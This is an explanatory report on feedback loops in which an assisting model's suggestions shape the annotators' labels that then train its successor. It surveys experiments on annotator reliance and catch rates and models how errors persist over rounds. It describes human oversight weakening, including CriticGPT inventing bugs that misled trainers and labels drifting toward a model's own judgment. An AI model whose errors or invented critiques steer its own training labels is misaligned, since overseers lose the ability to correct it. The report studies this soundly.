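# Feedback loops when an assisting model's judgments re-enter its own training labels

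## How a model's judgment gets back into its own training labels

Developers train a language model in stages. The first and largest stage teaches it to continue text, mostly from the internet. Later stages shape how it answers people, which requires human judgments about which answers are good. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and records which is better as a preference label. The developer uses many of these labels to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers roughly as the annotators would, and then uses its scores to train the language model further. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this works as well as it does partly because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

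*Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (OpenAI, 2024) warns that as ChatGPT improves, its mistakes grow subtler and harder for the people comparing its answers to spot. One remedy is to show annotators a model's assessment of the answers, but that assessment can influence their labels. A feedback loop forms when those labels are used to train the same model, its successor or a close relative, and the newly trained model then advises the next annotators.

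### One label's way round the loop

In a task OpenAI used as an illustration in 2024, a user asks for a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside a directory named /safedir. Answer A checks whether the file's full path begins with "/safedir". Answer B works out which directory the file is really in and compares that with /safedir. Answer A is insecure because the path of a neighbouring directory named /safedir-old also begins with "/safedir". The assisting model caught this flaw in OpenAI's illustration, but suppose it had missed it. The annotator sees that the model gave A 8 out of 10, with the comment "clear and correct", and B 5 out of 10, with the comment "needlessly complicated". The annotator is not a security specialist, has a few minutes for the item, and picks A.

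This labelling step takes a prompt, two answers, and a score and critique for each answer. It outputs only the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, so the record omits the scores and critiques that determined the choice. Lambert notes that even where annotators mark their preference on an eight-point scale, developers have reduced it to a binary signal before training the reward model.

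Next comes the reward model. It takes in a batch of such records and, in the usual design (the Bradley–Terry model), assigns each answer y to a prompt x a number r(x, y). The predicted probability that A beats B is

p = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training pushes p up for every recorded choice. So the reward model that leaves this step gives slightly more credit to checks on the first characters of a path, and to whatever else A has in common with other chosen answers.

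The developer then trains the language model on prompts and those reward scores, producing a new version that writes code like A more often. The developer prompts or trains this version to write critiques, and it becomes the annotators' adviser for the next batch. If it has learned that A's method is sound, it gives them the same bad advice as before.

Developers usually collect preference data in more than one batch. Lambert explains that they want this data to be "on-policy", meaning that the answers being compared come from the current family of models, so they collect fresh labels as the model changes. He describes a typical data vendor contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries, and Meta collected the preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

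The assistant is the model whose suggestion, score or critique the annotator sees while labelling. The trained model is the model that the developer fits to the resulting labels. It may be the assistant's next version, in which case the loop is completely closed. It may also be another model, related or not, which can pick up the assistant's mistakes without passing them back to the assistant. A label is assisted if the annotator saw the assistant's output first, and unassisted if the annotator saw no model output about the right answer.

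The annotation guidelines in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describe an interface for collecting labels without a model's help. Sixteen annotators saw a query and two machine-written reports, labeled "Report 1" and "Report 2" with nothing to reveal which system wrote which, and had to choose one and give the main reason. Unassisted labels can still be shaped by other people's judgment. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that when OpenAI chose annotators for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, those who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time faced a "soft" rejection. This influence was human and deliberate, because the researchers had chosen their own judgment as the target and wanted the labels to extend it.

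Most finished labels go into the training set. The rest go into a test set, where they serve as gold labels, the answers a developer treats as correct when measuring a model. If the label "A is better" goes into the test set, the test rewards a model that misses the security hole, as the assistant did, and penalizes one that detects it.

### What the annotator may be looking at

An assisting model can fill in a label before the annotator sees the item. In the experiment in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected an AI system's annotations of tables of emissions data. Annotators on Meta's Segment Anything project corrected object outlines in much the same way. Unlike other forms of help, a pre-filled label counts as agreement if the annotator does nothing. The design of the screen matters too. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), all five annotators of an item agreed 8% of the time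 without help and 38% of the time when GPT-4's suggested labels were already highlighted.

The assistant may instead supply text for the annotator to use or edit, such as a draft answer, a justification or, less obviously, guidance on how to judge. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, had language models write, for each pair of answers, a list of the qualities a good answer should have and a guideline for deciding between the two. Annotators checked and edited this material, then used it to judge the answers. Such a guideline can favour one answer without naming it. In the file-path example, "Prefer the simplest code that works" would tilt the annotator towards A before they had read either answer.

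A model's judgment can also reach annotators as a score or verdict. To save time on questions with a definite answer, Liu and colleagues had language models mark each response "correct" or "incorrect" in advance. Annotators still read the responses "in general", but no longer had to consult a model themselves. A verdict without an explanation is quick to read and gives the annotator little to dispute.

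A critique gives annotators more to check. OpenAI's CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to find errors in ChatGPT's code, pointed to the faulty line in the file-path function and explained how someone could exploit it. A competent annotator can check whether such a critique is right, but this takes effort and skill. OpenAI acknowledged that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after reading about bugs that CriticGPT had invented.

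Finally, an annotator may consult a chatbot without telling anyone. The model still influences the label, just as in the other cases, but the developer records the label as unassisted.

### Three other loops

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) lists several feedback loops in AI development, including one that occurs when annotators hand their work to AI models or are influenced by their use of AI. Three related processes are easy to confuse with this loop.

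In self-training, a model trains on labels it produced, with no person in between. The second stage of the Skywork project comes close to this, because language models and an earlier reward model did all the filtering and relabelling of tens of millions of pairs. In the labelling loop, a person can overrule the model on any item, so the outcome depends on how often they do.

Model collapse is the deterioration that can follow when developers train models on text that earlier models wrote. Kolt and colleagues describe how errors and biases could compound from one generation to the next. In the file-path example, the damage comes from one wrong choice between two answers. Both answers are machine-written by design, but that does no damage in itself, and replacing them with human-written code would not correct the choice.

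Performative prediction means that a prediction changes the thing it predicts. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give the example of a bank whose model rates a borrower as risky, so that the bank charges more interest, and the extra burden brings about the default. Answer A, by contrast, stays insecure however many annotators approve of it: only the record changes. (Fybish and Susnjak's survey also has a broader category, the "ML model feedback loop", for any case in which training or validation data depend on decisions based on earlier predictions. The labelling loop fits there.)

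### Where the practice is on record

Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI, a developer of open models, give the fullest public account of model-assisted preference labelling. They assembled 40 million preference pairs and trained eight reward models on 26 million of them. Fewer than 20 annotators worked for about nine months, spending 10 seconds to 5 minutes on each pair. Under the protocol, annotators could use search engines and many language models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They could not rely fully on a model, and they made the final judgment themselves. Liu and colleagues "still consider this process 'human annotation'", so a dataset described as "human-annotated" may therefore have model-assisted labels.

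In this project, the assisted human labels were first used as a gold set for testing the reward model, which was trained on "silver" labels produced by language models. But the gold set also influenced the training. Over eight rounds, the team used it to pick the best version of the reward model and to find which kinds of pairs the model got wrong, so they could label more of them. The team also put gold examples in the prompts of the models that produced the silver labels, and later trained a separate reward model on the gold labels to filter the rest of the data.

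Liu and colleagues also report that, on questions with a definite answer, people without language models matched the gold labels 81% of the time, while the full combination of language models, human guidance and retrieved examples matched them 93% of the time. Some of this gap may arise because the annotators who set the gold labels had language models available, so the result doesn't prove that model help makes labels more accurate.

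This falls slightly short of a full feedback loop, because the chatbots that annotators consulted were finished products of other companies, and the project did not retrain them on its labels. The models that wrote the guidelines were more closely related to the trained models. They included members of the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, and Skywork built its reward models on smaller members of the same families. The project therefore documents repeated rounds of assisted labelling in which some of the assisting models were related to the model being trained.

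OpenAI came closer to describing a closed loop. In June 2024 it said it was "beginning the work" of bringing models like CriticGPT into its labelling pipeline, and that applying RLHF to GPT-4 could help people produce better RLHF data for GPT-4. It does not seem to have said since whether it did this.

Other large developers have published even less. In its account of post-training, *Gemini 2.5* (2025) mentions "leveraging the model itself" for quality control when Google prepares data for fine-tuning and reward modelling. This could mean that the model sorts finished labels or that it advises the raters. The passage on reinforcement learning in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), on Google's open models, names human feedback as a source for the reward models but does not describe how the raters worked.

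Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has a short section on crowd workers, who do "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", but it doesn't describe what they see on their screens. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model lists preference data and synthetic data, some of it from Anthropic models that are not on the market, but doesn't explain how the preferences were determined.

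Such silence is normal in the industry. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 points of disclosure, including the instructions they give to data workers. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, and training data was among the most opaque topics. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlaps with the tests it reports, which matters here because a label can be used in both. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Lambert, an industry insider, writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them. We therefore can't infer from these documents whether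 the large laboratories show model output to their raters.

Laboratories may not know when contractors use AI to produce training labels. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported in September that several contractors had lost their work on OpenAI's models for using AI to do it. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, which draws on his report, some projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors, and one worker said that colleagues use AI "all the time". The rules describe detection software as unreliable and bar reviewers from using it. Reviewers are told to look for signs such as repetitive phrasing and unusually fast work. Those signs can reveal a pasted paragraph, but when a contractor only chooses between A and B, reviewers have no phrasing to inspect.

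HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* relays similar testimony from New Scientist interviews, including that of a man who used AI against the rules and was then promoted to a post where he had to catch others doing it. All this comes from a handful of anonymous workers and gives no usable estimate of how many labels chatbots have influenced. Still, undisclosed chatbot use weakens the common safeguard of collecting several independent judgments per item. For the open dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), three to five annotators judged each sample, and the final label used the three judgments that agreed most. If two or three of the annotators on an item had secretly asked the same chatbot, a rule like that would favour the chatbot's answer and treat the human dissenter as the outlier.

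## How far a suggestion moves the recorded label

Reliance, written a, is the weight of the assistant's suggestion in an assisted label. It ranges from 0, when annotators ignore the suggestion and the assistant's mistakes never reach the training data, to 1, when they copy it and the labels only repeat the assistant's answers. Real annotators fall somewhere in between.

To measure how much people rely on the assistant, an experiment needs to find out both how often they agree with it and what similar people record for the same items when they see no suggestion. The comparison is needed because people would have agreed with the assistant some of the time anyway.

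### Crowd workers and GPT-4's themes

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara ran the fullest experiment of this kind in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, using 200 quotes from small-group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Annotators ticked which of 20 themes applied to each quote. The themes included mistrust of the vaccine and the influence of family and friends on health decisions. Five people labelled each quote in each version of the task, and nobody worked on more than one version. Counting a partial repeat with conversations from Boston, 410 people made over 7,000 annotations.

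The control group saw only the quotes. A second group also saw GPT-4's themes, listed under each quote as "Suggested tags", and a third saw the same list with a note that the tags came from AI. A fourth group saw GPT-4's themes already highlighted among the answer options.

A theme became one of the crowd's labels if at least three of the five annotators ticked it. Without suggestions, the crowd's labels included 40% of the themes GPT-4 proposed. With suggestions, they included 81–87%, depending on the version.

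Haste doesn't seem to explain this. Annotators spent an average of 54 seconds on a quote without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with suggestions from GPT-4, although the assisted groups also had to answer a question about how helpful the suggestions were. The assisted groups failed the comprehension checks about as often as the control group and reported feeling more confident in their answers.

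Suggestions could have a large effect on individual themes. "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest personal motive in the unassisted labels, with 4 occurrences. When annotators saw GPT-4's list, it occurred 19 times and tied for second among personal motives. A health department using the assisted labels would have got a different picture of why people chose to be vaccinated.

These labels can also serve as gold labels for testing GPT-4. Schroeder and colleagues scored it with F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are also gold labels) with recall (the share of gold labels that the model found):

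F1 = 2 × shared labels / (model's labels + gold labels).

The reported scores for "Basing decisions on data" fit best if GPT-4 proposed the theme for 18 quotes, so this example assumes that number. (An appendix table lists 12, which fits neither score.) The unassisted crowd gave the theme to 4 quotes, all among GPT-4's 18, so F1 is 2 × 4 / (18 + 4) = .36. The assisted crowd gave it to 19 quotes, 15 of them among GPT-4's 18, so F1 is 2 × 15 / (18 + 19) = .81. GPT-4's own labels are the same in both calculations. Its average F1 across all 20 themes rose from .47 to .79 only because the gold labels had become more similar to its own.

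### From agreement to reliance

Suppose an annotator adopts the suggestion with probability a, and otherwise records whatever they would have recorded alone. If people agree with the assistant at a rate A₀ without seeing its suggestions, their agreement when they do see them is A₁ = a + (1 − a)A₀. Rearranged, this gives

a = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

Reliance is the rise in agreement, A₁ − A₀, divided by the largest rise possible, 1 − A₀. For the New York quotes, A₀ is 0.40 and A₁ is between 0.81 and 0.87, so reliance is between 0.68 and 0.78. This measure covers only themes that GPT-4 proposed. Annotators may also have dropped themes because GPT-4 left them out, and the overlap figures do not capture that.

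The estimate describes the crowd's majority label, which is the one that enters the dataset. A single annotator's reliance was probably lower, because a majority vote amplifies the effect of a suggestion that everyone sees. If five people each give a proposed theme 45% of the time, independently, at least three of them give it 41% of the time. If each person's rate rises to 70%, the majority's rate rises to 84%. Reliance in this example is 0.45 for each person and 0.73 for the majority. Real annotators' answers are not independent, since some quotes are easier than others, so the example shows only the direction of the effect.

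Schroeder and colleagues caution that crowd workers may be unusually easy to sway, and that specialists might behave differently. An earlier and much smaller experiment gives little reassurance about specialists. Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, asked four policy experts to assign topics to the paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one transcript alone and another with GPT-4's topics on display. Agreement with GPT-4 averaged 43.9% for the unassisted transcripts and 71.5% for the assisted ones. (These are values of Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100% is perfect agreement.)

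Choi and colleagues also report that the experts gave 44.0% of GPT-4's topic labels when unassisted and 71.4% when assisted. By the formula above, that is a reliance of 0.49. This is lower than the crowd workers' 0.68 to 0.78, but the experts' answers were not pooled by vote, so the fairer comparison is with a single crowd worker. Reliance ranged from about 0.09 to 0.78 across the four transcripts. A different expert supplied the unassisted labels for each transcript, so some of that variation may come from differences between the experts.

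Unlike the crowd workers, the experts sped up, from 96 words a minute to 225. They also relied on GPT-4 to decide which topics to look for. In an earlier stage of the study, two of them drew up a list of topics using 22 suggestions from GPT-4, and spent most of their effort merging and deleting them. They finished with 12 topics, while the two experts working without suggestions finished with 27. GPT-4's suggestions had omitted "Policing and Surveillance", which the experts insisted on keeping when all four met to agree on a final list.

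### Persuasion or copying

A rise in agreement can make the labels better or worse. The assistant's suggestion may have shown the annotator something they had overlooked, or led them to accept a mistake they would have avoided alone. The reliance formula gives the same value in both cases.

Suppose an assistant chooses between two answers on each of 200 items, and is right on 140 and wrong on 60. Annotators working alone are right 70% of the time on both kinds of item, so they agree with the assistant on 98 of the 140 and 18 of the 60, or 58% overall. When they see the assistant's suggestions, agreement rises by 42 items to 79%. Reliance is 0.5 regardless of how many of those 42 items the assistant got right, but the catch rate c, the probability that an annotator corrects a wrong suggestion, depends heavily on that number.

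| Source of the 42 extra agreements | Agreement with assistant | Reliance | Catch rate | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All from right suggestions | 79% | 0.5 | 70% | 91% |
| Half from right, half from wrong suggestions | 79% | 0.5 | 35% | 70% |
| All from wrong suggestions | 79% | 0.5 | 0% | 49% |

To tell these cases apart, researchers need a trustworthy answer for each item from a source that the assistant did not influence. Such answers are hard to get for subjective tasks like the New York quotes. GPT-4 may have identified themes that the unassisted crowd missed, or it may have interpreted the themes differently. Schroeder and colleagues consider the second explanation possible, and their data offer some support for it. When they scored Llama 3.1 against GPT-4's labels, its average F1 was .62, well above what either model scored against unassisted people's labels.

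*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) had gold labels, and its task was closer to what AI developers ask of annotators. Raters recruited online judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. An assistant searched the web for evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the assistant had little confidence and was right only about 60% of the time.

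On sentences that the assistant judged correctly, unassisted raters were right 71.3% of the time. Raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdicts were right 86% of the time, a reliance of 0.51 on correct suggestions. On sentences that the assistant judged wrongly, unassisted raters were right 61.5% of the time, and raters who saw the same display were significantly less accurate. The losses offset the gains, so overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

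Another group in Jain and colleagues' study saw only the assistant's search results and selected quotations. These raters were right 79.3% of the time when the assistant's hidden verdict was right and 64.0% when it was wrong. The second figure was not statistically different from the accuracy of raters working alone. The group had no verdict to copy, so the improvement must have come from the evidence, and the result measures persuasion with little or no copying.

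GPT-4 is now several generations old, and people may respond differently to a better assistant. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used the more recent GPT-5-mini in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They picked questions on which the model had low confidence, from tasks ranging from reading comprehension to spotting deception, and showed lay participants its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Participants' accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model's own answer was right. When it was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

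Xu and colleagues interpret this as overreliance. The result is milder than the one for Gemini's sentences, however, because when the model was wrong, participants caught few additional errors but did not become less accurate. Offering an alternative answer helped only partly, because participants tended to fix on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

### How many planted errors people catch

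The most direct way to measure the catch rate is to plant errors. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman, Kern and Kreuter showed 2,784 online participants ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a value that the researchers had written themselves but presented as an AI system's reading of the table, and participants had to decide whether it was right. The first three values were either all right or all wrong, to test whether first impressions matter. Of the remaining seven, which counted towards the results, four were wrong.

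Participants caught 82% of the values with a typing error, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. But they caught only 31% when spotting the error required understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. The flaw in the file-path example is of this harder kind, because nothing in answer A looks wrong until the annotator thinks about how directory names work.

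Participants could also be too suspicious. On one table the suggested value was correct, but confirming it required knowing two ways of accounting for purchased electricity, and only 21% accepted it.

Three changes to the task made little difference. Whether the first three suggestions were right or wrong had no clear effect on later answers, and neither did offering a bonus to the most accurate 10%. Participants who had to type in the correct value after rejecting a suggestion rejected somewhat fewer suggestions, both right and wrong. In a simple comparison, their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for those who did not have to type in a correction, but this difference disappeared in the fuller statistical analysis.

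Attitudes towards AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Beck and colleagues had surveyed some of the participants a week earlier, without mentioning the annotation task. Those more favourable towards AI and automation let more errors through. Sceptics rejected more correct suggestions, but they caught enough wrong ones to be more accurate overall. Over half of the participants had not taken the survey, and they performed much like those favourable towards AI. Beck and colleagues consider the unsurveyed group typical of an ordinary annotation project. The study could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about sceptics may explain their better results. Still, a catch rate measured with one workforce may not hold for another.

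It would be tempting to conclude that participants copied 69% of the harder errors. However, a low catch rate can also mean that people lacked the knowledge to do better. Suppose annotators copy a wrong suggestion with probability a, and otherwise judge for themselves and are right with probability h. Then

c = (1 − a)h.

A catch rate of 31% could come from annotators who ignore the suggestion and are right 31% of the time (a = 0, h = 0.31), or from annotators who copy it half the time and would otherwise be right 62% of the time (a = 0.5, h = 0.62). Better training would help the first group, while hiding the suggestion would help the second. The experiment measured the catch rate but not reliance, because it had no group without suggestions, a gap Beck and colleagues acknowledge.

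Such a control group should use the same screen layout as the others. Beck (2025) reports in *Improving Annotation Quality* that people labelled hate speech differently depending on whether the questions appeared on one screen or two, even without AI suggestions. If the layouts differ between groups, researchers could mistake a layout effect for reliance on the suggestions.

### Preference comparisons

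None of these experiments asked people to choose the better of two answers, the judgment RLHF depends on. Few experiments seem to have compared raters' choices with and without a model's verdict on the pair, and there may be none from 2026. Yet Liu and colleagues let their annotators consult language models about such pairs.

Recent research on preference labels has concentrated on other weaknesses. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people form many of their recorded preferences on the spot rather than reporting settled opinions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators from existing data reversed the majority's judgment of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators did not notice when their preferences had been swapped, and that reward models learned from the resulting unstable labels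 with no visible change in the usual test scores. An assistant might easily sway people who hold their preferences this loosely, but neither paper tested that.

The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could take pairs like the two file-path functions and randomly assign annotators to see a verdict for A or a verdict for B. If p is the share who would choose A unaided, then under the model of reliance used above, a + (1 − a)p of the first group would choose A, and (1 − a)p of the second. The difference is a, so researchers could measure reliance without knowing which answer is better. For example, if 80% choose A after seeing a verdict for A and 35% choose A after seeing a verdict for B, reliance is 0.45.

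The same figures imply that about 64% would choose A unaided. A third group that saw no verdict would test this. If that group's share is not close to 64%, verdicts for A and for B must differ in how strongly they influence the choice, perhaps because one of them is easier to believe. Including pairs with a known flaw would also give the catch rate.

Developers could also measure reliance during ordinary labelling. For *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual dataset about the characteristics of speakers, annotators recorded a judgment before they saw the model's. If annotators can then revise their answer, each item gets both an unassisted and an assisted label from the same person. Jain and colleagues note that committing to an answer first can reduce overreliance, so this method may underestimate reliance in projects that show the suggestion from the start.

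All these estimates describe a single round of labelling, because none of the teams retrained an assistant on the labels and gave it back to annotators. The model weight, w, measures how much of the assistant's judgment the next model receives. It equals reliance multiplied by the share of labels that are assisted. If reliance is 0.7 and half the labels are assisted, w is 0.35.

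## When repeated rounds settle on the model's judgment

When each trained model becomes the next assistant, the effect of a suggestion can carry over from round to round. The series of models may settle on the judgment annotators would have recorded unaided, the original assistant's judgment, or something else. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves that reusing assisted labels need not entrench the assistant's errors, even though every round feeds them back. Under suitable conditions, retraining recovers a signal that does not depend on the model, even if the model influences the data far more than that signal does.

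Three simple models, which differ in how annotators combine the suggestion with their own judgment, illustrate what the outcome depends on. All three assume that annotators behave the same way in every round, although in practice they may come to trust the assistant more. They also assume that there are enough labels for chance differences to average out and, unless stated otherwise, that each new version of the assistant learns only from the latest labels. The numbers are examples, not measurements from a labelling project.

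### Averaging

Suppose annotators score answers from 0 to 100. Working alone, they give a certain kind of answer 60 on average, while the assistant gives it 70. The assistant's deviation from the human judgment, e, is 10 points. With reliance a, the average assisted score is 70a + 60(1 − a), and unassisted scores stay at 60. Across the whole training set, the labels therefore deviate by w × e, where w is the model weight. Training may add a systematic error of its own, the learner bias b. The next model's deviation is

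e(next) = w × e + b.

If b is 0, all labels are assisted and reliance is 0.8, the deviation falls from 10 points to 8, then to 6.4, and to 1.1 after ten rounds. Annotators give up 80% of their disagreement with the assistant in each round, but the remaining 20% moves the labels towards 60, and nothing renews the assistant's error. The deviation shrinks towards zero for any w below 1, but more slowly when w is higher.

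Hardt gives the example of a click that depends 90% on how a platform's model ranks an item and 10% on the item's quality. Repeated retraining still settles on quality, but it can take many rounds. At that weight (w = 0.9), a deviation of 10 points takes 22 rounds to fall below 1 point. A project with 14 rounds, the number of batches in which Meta collected preference data for Llama 2, would end with a deviation of 2.3 points.

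Keeping old labels slows this down further. Hardt analyses language models that train on a growing pool of real and model-written text, and the same arithmetic applies to labels. If w is 0.8 and each model learns only from the latest batch, the remaining error halves in about three more rounds. If every batch stays in the pool, the total number of rounds must eventually grow 32-fold to halve the error.

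Hardt proves that the initial error still shrinks to zero when the human share of the labels, 1 − w, decreases over time, as long as the human shares of all the rounds add up to infinity. They do if the share is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, then 1/4, and so on. But if the share starts at 1/2 and halves every round, about 29% of the initial error remains permanently.

Learner bias changes the result more than reliance does. For example, a reward model might learn to favour short code slightly more than its labels do. Suppose this adds 2 points each round, and the first assistant agrees perfectly with the annotators. The deviation then grows as follows.

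| Rounds of retraining | Half the labels assisted, reliance 0.8 (w = 0.4) | All labels assisted, reliance 0.8 (w = 0.8) | All labels copied (w = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 10 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 8.9 | 20 |
| Final deviation | 3.3 | 10 | no limit |

At the fixed point, the next deviation equals the current one, so e = b/(1 − w). With all labels assisted, that is 2/0.2, or 10 points. With half of them assisted, it is 2/0.6, or 3.3 points. An assistant that began 30 points too high would end up at the same values, because the starting error dies out as before. (The factor 1/(1 − w) also appears in a bound on bias amplification proved by Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*.)

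When w is 1, human judgment has no influence. The assistant's initial error stays the same if b is 0 and otherwise grows by b every round until it reaches the end of the scale. The developer may see nothing wrong, because the labels agree with the model. Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning*, simulated this with synthetic data. When exact copies of the model's predictions replaced the original outcomes, the gap between predictions and data shrank towards zero.

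Developers could estimate w from three successive versions of the model, using a method that Hardt describes. If the versions score the same answers 60, 62 and 63.6 on average, the changes are 2 and 1.6. Their ratio, 0.8, is w, and the scores will settle at 70 if nothing else changes. But developers can't infer the annotators' own judgment from these scores, because the scores would follow the same path if the human judgment were 60 and training added 2 points each time, or if the human judgment were 70 and training added nothing. The model is drifting away from the annotators in the first case and approaching them in the second, and developers can tell which is happening only by collecting unassisted labels.

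The fact that labels have stopped changing is not evidence that they are correct. *DDSL* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly relabels financial market data without annotators. About 20–22% of labels changed after the first feedback round, but only 3–5% changed between the fourth and fifth. Further rounds brought the system closer to a fixed point, but which fixed point it approached depended on the weight given to the model's feedback.

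### Correcting right-or-wrong labels

Some labels can't be averaged, because a suggestion is either accepted or changed. Suppose the assistant makes a suggestion for every item and is wrong on a share E of them. Annotators correct a wrong suggestion with probability c, the catch rate, and replace a right one with a wrong label with probability d, the spoil rate. If the next model is wrong as often as its labels are, its error rate is

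E(next) = (1 − c) × E + d × (1 − E).

The error rate settles at d/(c + d), where c is the catch rate and d is the spoil rate, provided c and d are not both 0 or both 1. With a catch rate of 0.3, close to the 31% that Beck and colleagues measured for errors that required knowledge of emissions rules, and a spoil rate of 0.02, it settles at 0.02/0.32, or 6.25%. An assistant that starts with a 20% error rate improves to 15.6% after one round and 8.2% after five. One that starts at 1% gets worse, reaching 2.7% after one round and then rising toward 6.25%.

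A spoil rate of 2% matters this much because most suggestions are right, so annotators have many more chances to spoil a label than to repair one. At an error rate of 6.25%, they repair the labels of about 1.9% of all items and spoil the same number. Either halving the spoil rate or doubling the catch rate would lower the final error rate to 3.2%.

People sometimes make a model's good suggestions worse, even when they could easily avoid it. Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, asked participants to pack the most valuable set of items into a knapsack without exceeding a weight limit. The screen showed the values of both the model's solution and the participant's own, yet some participants submitted a solution worth less than the model's.

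Sühr and colleagues also analyze repeated rounds more generally by comparing how well people perform with a model's help to how well the model performs alone. If people do better than the model, a new model trained on their decisions improves on the old one, and if they do worse, the new model is worse. The process is stable where the two perform equally well. With constant catch and spoil rates there is only one such point, but if people respond differently to good and bad models there may be several, and the quality of the first model can determine which one the series reaches.

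Sühr and colleagues' study had 1,408 participants and six models of different quality. People helped by the weakest model, whose solutions averaged 72% of the maximum value, reached 89.4%. People helped by the best model, which averaged 92%, improved on it by only half a percentage point, which was not statistically significant. The researchers infer that the process would settle near 92%, slightly above the 90.9% that people achieved alone. This is a projection, since they trained the six models on optimal solutions and never gave participants a model trained on earlier participants' answers.

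How much annotators rely on the model's suggestions may have no effect on where the error rate settles. If they copy the same fraction a of right and wrong suggestions, the catch rate c is (1 − a)h, as before, where h is how often they are right when they judge for themselves. The spoil rate d is (1 − a)(1 − h). The error rate settles at d/(c + d), where (1 − a) cancels, leaving 1 − h, the annotators' own error rate. The catch rate of 0.3 and spoil rate of 0.02 fit annotators who copy 68% of the time and would be wrong on 6.25% of items if they worked alone. As with averaging, more copying slows the process without changing the result, unless annotators copy everything.

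The result does change when annotators copy right and wrong suggestions at different rates. If these annotators copied 80% of right suggestions but only 50% of wrong ones, the error rate would settle at 2.6%, well below their own. If they copied 50% of right suggestions and 80% of wrong ones, perhaps because the assistant's mistakes were unusually plausible, it would settle at 14.3%.

Annotators never catch some kinds of errors. With c at 0, the error rate for that class of items never falls, and any spoiling raises it. Suppose 5% of all items resemble the file-path example, where the insecure function looks fine, and the assistant gets all of them wrong. If the other 95% settle at an error rate of 6.25%, the overall error rate is 10.9%. The average catch rate also falls over the rounds, because annotators gradually remove the errors they can see, and the ones they can't see make up a growing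 share of the rest. If the assistant was wrong on 20% of all items at first, including this 5%, the average catch rate drops from 22.5% to about 16%, although no annotator has become less careful.

Unassisted labels would correct these errors only if annotators can spot the flaw when they work without the suggestion.

These limits are hard to detect from corrections alone, because an error that nobody catches doesn't affect the correction rate. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) describes nine rounds in which an annotator corrected the output of a parser, a program that analyses sentence structure, for documents in medieval Latin. The share of words and symbols that the annotator changed levelled off after the fourth round, as did the parser's test scores. The paper recommends using this correction rate to decide when to stop if a project cannot afford an independent gold standard. A levelling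 off is a reasonable sign that more rounds will bring little improvement. But in the example with a catch rate of 0.3, the correction rate also levels off, at 3.75% of items, and half of those "corrections" are mistakes.

### Adding the suggestion to one's own view

Annotators may also treat the assistant as a second source of evidence. An annotator who leans towards answer B, and then learns that the assistant prefers B too, may become more confident than either was alone. Averaging can't produce this effect, because if the annotator and the assistant both give B a 73% chance of being better, their average is also 73%.

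Evidence is easier to add up when probabilities are converted into log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), so 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes 1, and 88% becomes 2. Negative values favour the other answer, so −1 means 27%. In a Bradley–Terry reward model, the first answer's score minus the second's is the log-odds that the first beats the second.

Independent pieces of evidence can be added in log-odds, but people also add evidence that is not independent. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, study this mistake, known as correlation neglect. They give the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of people. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. One flag makes the disease 6.5% likely, and two independent flags make it 83.1% likely. But if the AI system had only repeated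 the doctor's reading of the same test, the probability would still be 6.5%.

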